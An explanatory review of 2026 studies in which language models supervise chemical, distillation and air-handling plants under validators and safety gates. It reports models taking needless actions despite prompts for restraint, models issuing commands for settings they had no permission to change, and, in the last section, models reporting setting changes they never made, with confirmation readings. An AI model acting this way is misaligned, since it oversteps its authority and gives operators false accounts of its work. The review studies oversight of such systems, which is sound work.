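A disruption predictor does part of a supervisor's work, but it outputs only one number. A language model can do much more of an operator's job, such as reading a report on the plant, naming a likely fault and changing several settings, so it needs supervision itself. Alhazmi (2026), in *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management*, tested large reasoning models in this role, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The models managed abnormal situations, which are upsets that ordinary control loops can't handle and control-room operators deal with today.

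### The plant and its upsets

The plant is a revised version of the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant on which Jang and colleagues tested DEPLOY-RL. Gases react in a cooled vessel and form liquid products. A condenser and a separator recover the liquid, a compressor returns unreacted gas to the reactor, and a column called the stripper purifies the product. Because of this recycling, a disturbance in one vessel can reappear in another hours later.

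The plant trips if the reactor's pressure reaches 3,000 kPa, its temperature reaches 175 °C, or the volume of liquid in the reactor, separator or stripper leaves a fixed range. Within these limits, conventional loops adjust eleven valves and the reactor's stirrer every 36 seconds. A control scheme from 1996 adds composition trims to these loops, which correct the mix of reactants, and overrides, which cut production as the pressure nears its limit.

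The plant has full conventional control when both functions are on. Every test of a language model started with both off, but the model could switch them on. Alhazmi justifies this starting point by saying that real plants often run this way, because a composition analyser is out of service or staff have left the advanced loops in manual.

In five of the 13 scenarios, the basic loops are sufficient and the right decision is to do nothing. In five others, most of which involve a shift in the ratio of two reactants, the pressure rises to its trip point every time under the basic loops, but full control keeps the plant running. The other three set a new target for the product's composition that the basic loops cannot reach. Each scenario ran for 48 simulated hours with three different sets of measurement noise, giving 39 episodes per model.

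### What the model sees and may do

Each new alarm triggers a call to the model, as does a routine check every two hours. Calls are at least 15 minutes apart, with no more than 12 in an episode. The model receives a summary of the last four hours, with current readings, active alarms, settings and its own earlier actions. Software adds the time each variable would take to reach its limit, calculated by dividing its distance from the limit by its current rate of change, as Akintoye and Harrow do for process safety time. The summary also shows whether the flows into and out of the plant balance, and includes a simulator's forecast of the next six hours if nobody intervenes.

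The choice of quantities in the summary has a large effect. Alhazmi's first summary showed how close each variable was to its safety limit, but listed product targets only as settings beside the measurements. In one scenario with a new composition target, the main model did nothing, and the product stayed 13.6 percentage points off target. Once the summary included the deviation from target, the model switched on the composition trims in all nine episodes with a new target. The average error in those episodes fell from 4.8 to 0.3 points, with the same model and prompt.

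The model replies with one diagnosis from a list of 12 and one action. It can change the targets of the conventional loops, such as production rate or reactor pressure, within set ranges. It can also switch on the trims or the overrides, start one of four prepared procedures (such as a 25% production cut), order a controlled shutdown, or do nothing. It cannot command a valve directly or change a trip.

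### The two-stage validator

A validator checks every proposal before it reaches the plant. The first stage applies fixed rules. The action must be on the permitted list, the new target must lie within its range, the step must be small enough, and enough time must have passed since the last change.

For new targets and switched loops, the second stage copies the state of the plant and its controllers into a separate simulator and runs it six hours ahead twice, once with the proposed action and once without. It rejects the action if it would

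- cause a trip that would not otherwise happen,
- bring an expected trip forward by more than six minutes,
- leave less than 25 kPa of pressure margin, and at least 1 kPa less than doing nothing, or
- leave less than 3 °C of temperature margin, and at least 1 °C less than doing nothing.

Comparing the action with doing nothing is sensible because it lets the model try a partial rescue of a plant already failing. Liquid levels have no required margin, since the vessels are buffers that fill and empty, so an action passes even if the trial run ends with a vessel almost empty.

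After a rejection, the model receives the reason and may revise its proposal once. If the revision fails too, the plant continues without any action. Allowing only one retry limits the problem that Wan and colleagues found with repeated proposals. Black-Box Simplex also simulates plans in advance but, unlike Alhazmi's trial run, requires a plan to end in a state where the plant can remain.

### Results by model

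Alhazmi compared four model configurations against the basic loops, full conventional control, and a script of nine generic alarm-response rules. The script used the same summary, actions and validator as the models.

| | Episodes without a trip (of 39) | Needless interventions (of 15 episodes) | Correct diagnosis reached and kept (of 39) | Mean production (m³) | Proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
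| Basic loops | 24 | 0 | – | 754 | – |
| Full conventional control | 39 | 0 | – | 1,123 | – |
| Alarm-response rules | 39 | 4 | 3 | 961 | – |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort (main) | 39 | 9 | 22 | 999 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 38 | 7 | 24 | 987 | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37 | 12 | 10 | 1,001 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39 | 12 | 15 | 1,058 | 13 |

The models prevented a trip in 59 of the 60 episodes in which the plant would have tripped under the basic loops alone. However, GLM-5.2 caused two trips that would not have happened under the basic loops alone. The differences between models are too small to rank them on trips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the main configuration at $0.07 per episode instead of $2.32, but each model ran each scenario only three times.

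### What the language model adds

The main model, full conventional control and the alarm rules all avoided every trip, so the main model's record on trips is not a reason to install it. Full conventional control also produced 12% more than the main model and never intervened needlessly.

Further tests without language models show that this plant needs little reasoning to avoid a trip. In 192 runs of 64 more varied scenarios, full control kept the plant running 189 times and the alarm rules 191 times. Alhazmi also tried single fixed responses, and one of these, switching on the overrides at the first opportunity, prevented a trip in every scenario in all five families of disturbance. A simple fault classifier identified only about half of the faults correctly, but the actions based on its guesses avoided a trip in all 16 test scenarios.

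In the 64 scenarios, however, the alarm rules left the plant outside its operating constraints for over ten times as long as full control did, and they intervened in 78 of the 135 runs that needed no help. Alhazmi did not run the language models on these scenarios, so nobody knows whether they would have done better.

The models' clearest advantage is in diagnosis. The main model reached the right cause and kept to it in 22 episodes, while the rules did so in 3. That is useful to an operator deciding what to repair, but the model's first diagnosis was right in only 10 of the 39 episodes. These results support using the model as an adviser more than giving it control of the settings.

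The case for giving the model control is strongest in a plant whose advanced loops are off. But the model's main remedy in these tests was to switch those loops on, which an operator or a simple rule can also do. If the loops are off because the composition analyser has failed, the model presumably can't use the trims either. A fairer test of its reasoning would include faults that engineers have not already built a remedy for.

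### The three episodes that tripped

Claude Sonnet-5 at low effort failed when the ratio of reactants shifted just as the production target rose. It diagnosed a sticking valve, switched on the overrides and changed the vessel levels four times before it turned on the composition trims. The stripper overfilled and tripped the plant 11.6 hours into the episode. At high effort with the same noise, the model recognised the composition problem, switched on the trims first and kept the plant running. One pair of runs can't show that more effort generally prevents trips.

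One of GLM-5.2's failures began with random variations in the feed that the basic loops would have absorbed. The pressure was close to normal, but the model diagnosed several faults at once and took five actions between hours 4 and 9.6. Together, these actions caused a large surge of liquid between the vessels, which drained the stripper and tripped the plant at 16.5 hours.

GLM-5.2's other failure combined the same feed variations with a new product target. The model identified the feed problem and switched on the trims at hour 6. Half an hour later it abandoned this correct diagnosis and diagnosed a loss of feed that had not happened. The changes it then made overfilled the stripper, and the plant tripped at hour 22.

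### Removing the validator

Alhazmi repeated the main model's 39 episodes without the trial run, and then without any validator. All 39 still ran to the end both times.

This does not show that a validator is useless, because the main model rarely proposed anything for it to reject. In 468 decisions, the validator rejected three proposals, all for slightly oversized steps, and the trial run rejected none. The model could also test actions in the same simulator before proposing them, and it kept that tool when the validator was removed, according to Alhazmi's description of the test. Even if the 39 episodes were independent, finding no change in any of them would be compatible with a validator that makes a difference in up to 7% of episodes. GLM-5.2 had 27 rejections, so it would have been a much better subject for the experiment.

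The evidence in the validator's favour is no stronger. The trial run rejected only two proposals in the whole study, both in the low-effort Sonnet-5 episode that tripped anyway. (Alhazmi also writes that all three trips occurred without any rejections, which is consistent only if it refers to the actions that the plant carried out.)

In GLM-5.2's first failure, the model took its last action at hour 9.6. The six-hour trial simulation therefore ended at about hour 15.6, less than an hour before the stripper tripped. The level was probably already falling by then, but the validator had no rule about level margins. With a longer simulation or a minimum level, the validator might have rejected the action, although four earlier moves had already disturbed the plant.

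### Five missing safeguards

Alhazmi derives five further safeguards from these failures. The first is a gate that blocks any intervention while the forecast shows the plant staying within its limits and on target. The four configurations intervened in 40 of the 60 episodes that required no action, even though they were prompted to show restraint and an exact forecast showed no trip coming. Such a gate should have stopped GLM-5.2's five unnecessary actions. But in a small trial on four scenarios, a conservative gate cut the share of time in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran the plant without handing over to an operator from 100% to 41%. The gate also depends on the forecast, so it may block a necessary action if the simulator does not account for a disturbance.

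A rule for when to keep a diagnosis would address GLM-5.2's second failure. Once measurements have confirmed a diagnosis, the model should keep it until new measurements statistically contradict it. Without the confirmation requirement, the rule would have locked in the main model's wrong first diagnosis in most episodes.

The validator should also check sequences of actions and reject quick reversals of a target. In all three failures, every action the plant carried out had passed the validator, but the combined effect of these actions built up over 10 to 22 hours.

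After an action, software should compare the measured levels and pressures with the response the simulator predicted. This check matters more in a real plant, where the simulator will sometimes be wrong. If the measurements diverge from the prediction, control should pass to an operator or to a prepared routine that moves the plant to a safe intermediate state. This transfer, the fifth safeguard, resembles the backup in a Simplex design.

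The models in the main tests could do nothing or shut the plant down, but they could not call an operator. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to test such models in which holding, checking a reading or escalating to a person count as valid answers. It also evaluates the diagnosis and the action separately, because a model can identify the right fault and then exceed its authority or rely on a faulty sensor.

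### A simulator with perfect knowledge

The validator's simulator started from the exact values of all 50 variables that describe the plant's state, and it was given the current disturbance. A real plant's software would have to estimate the state from noisy measurements, without being given the disturbance.

Alhazmi chose this setup so that bad estimates could not explain the failures. It also makes the successes less informative. In the small trial with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a simulator with no information about disturbances reduced the time without an operator from 100% to 85%. The model and the validator also used the same simulator, so an error in it could make a bad action look safe to both. The trips are independent of that simulator, so they are the only dependable protection in this design.

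### Validators with weaker models

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) compares a simulated plant's response to faults with and without a language model, a comparison that Alhazmi's ablation lacks. The plant has a reactor, a distillation column and 11 independent trips. It stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios without a language model, and in five to eight with validated proposals from GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B.

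The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, had 13 stops with no validator and 7 with fixed checks on evidence, authority, procedures and limits. With a second language model as the judge, it had 15. The fixed checks therefore helped this weak model a great deal, while using the second model as a validator was worse than using none.

These results probably overstate the models' ability. The simulation paused while the models decided, and the validators that used a simulator had an exact copy of the plant's equations. Four of the ten kinds of fault were pump failures with a working standby pump, which a simple rule could start. In four scenarios where the condenser lost cooling, the researchers found no single action that would have saved the plant.

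Rejecting a proposal and asking for another helps only with some mistakes. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) tested two older models on a simulated mixing unit and a stirred reactor. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 60 of 60 runs on the mixing unit and 28 of 30 on the reactor, while GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 51 and 23. When the reactor's cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4o-mini failed in six of ten runs, and retries fixed none of them. The simulator could check actions only against faults that someone had already modelled.

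### A gate that blocked the specification

A validator can also be too strict. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026), a language model set purity targets for a simulated distillation column every five minutes. A gate simulated each proposal for 30 minutes and checked nine limits. It blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so the slightest overshoot counted as a violation. Under one set of operating conditions, the gate rejected the specification itself at the first step, which ended all 50 runs.

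The gate was still useful. In 318 cases it replaced an off-specification target with the correct one. It also limited a failure in which the model treated the column's drifting purity as its new target. The gate accepted the early steps because each looked safe for 30 minutes. Its fallback was the last accepted target, which had also drifted by the time the gate intervened. The gate then blocked the model's attempt to return to the specification. Falling back to the original specification would avoid the drifted target, but the gate would still need to check that the column could reach that specification safely.

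A clearer prompt removed this drift, which had affected six runs in ten. Rosenthal also found that the model without the gate did almost three times better than conventional predictive control at reaching targets from unusual starting conditions, but about ten times worse at rejecting disturbances. A plant could therefore use the model to plan changes of operating point and leave routine control to the conventional system.

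### Commands on a real plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language models change settings on a real air-handling plant in Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. The models brought the humidity or temperature into its target band in 12 of 14 runs. A fixed safety layer checked all 61 commands and rejected 25, including 15 for settings the model had no permission to change and 9 that exceeded the limit on total change. The researchers had not told the models these limits, so the rejections partly reflect the test's design. Still, the layer intervened often, unlike Alhazmi's validator with its main model.

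The models' reports were less reliable than their control. In at least four runs, the models reported changes they had never made. In one, the model sent no command for over three hours but reported five changes and gave confirmation readings for four. Operators should therefore rely on the records of the safety layer, which logs every command and reads the setting back from the plant.
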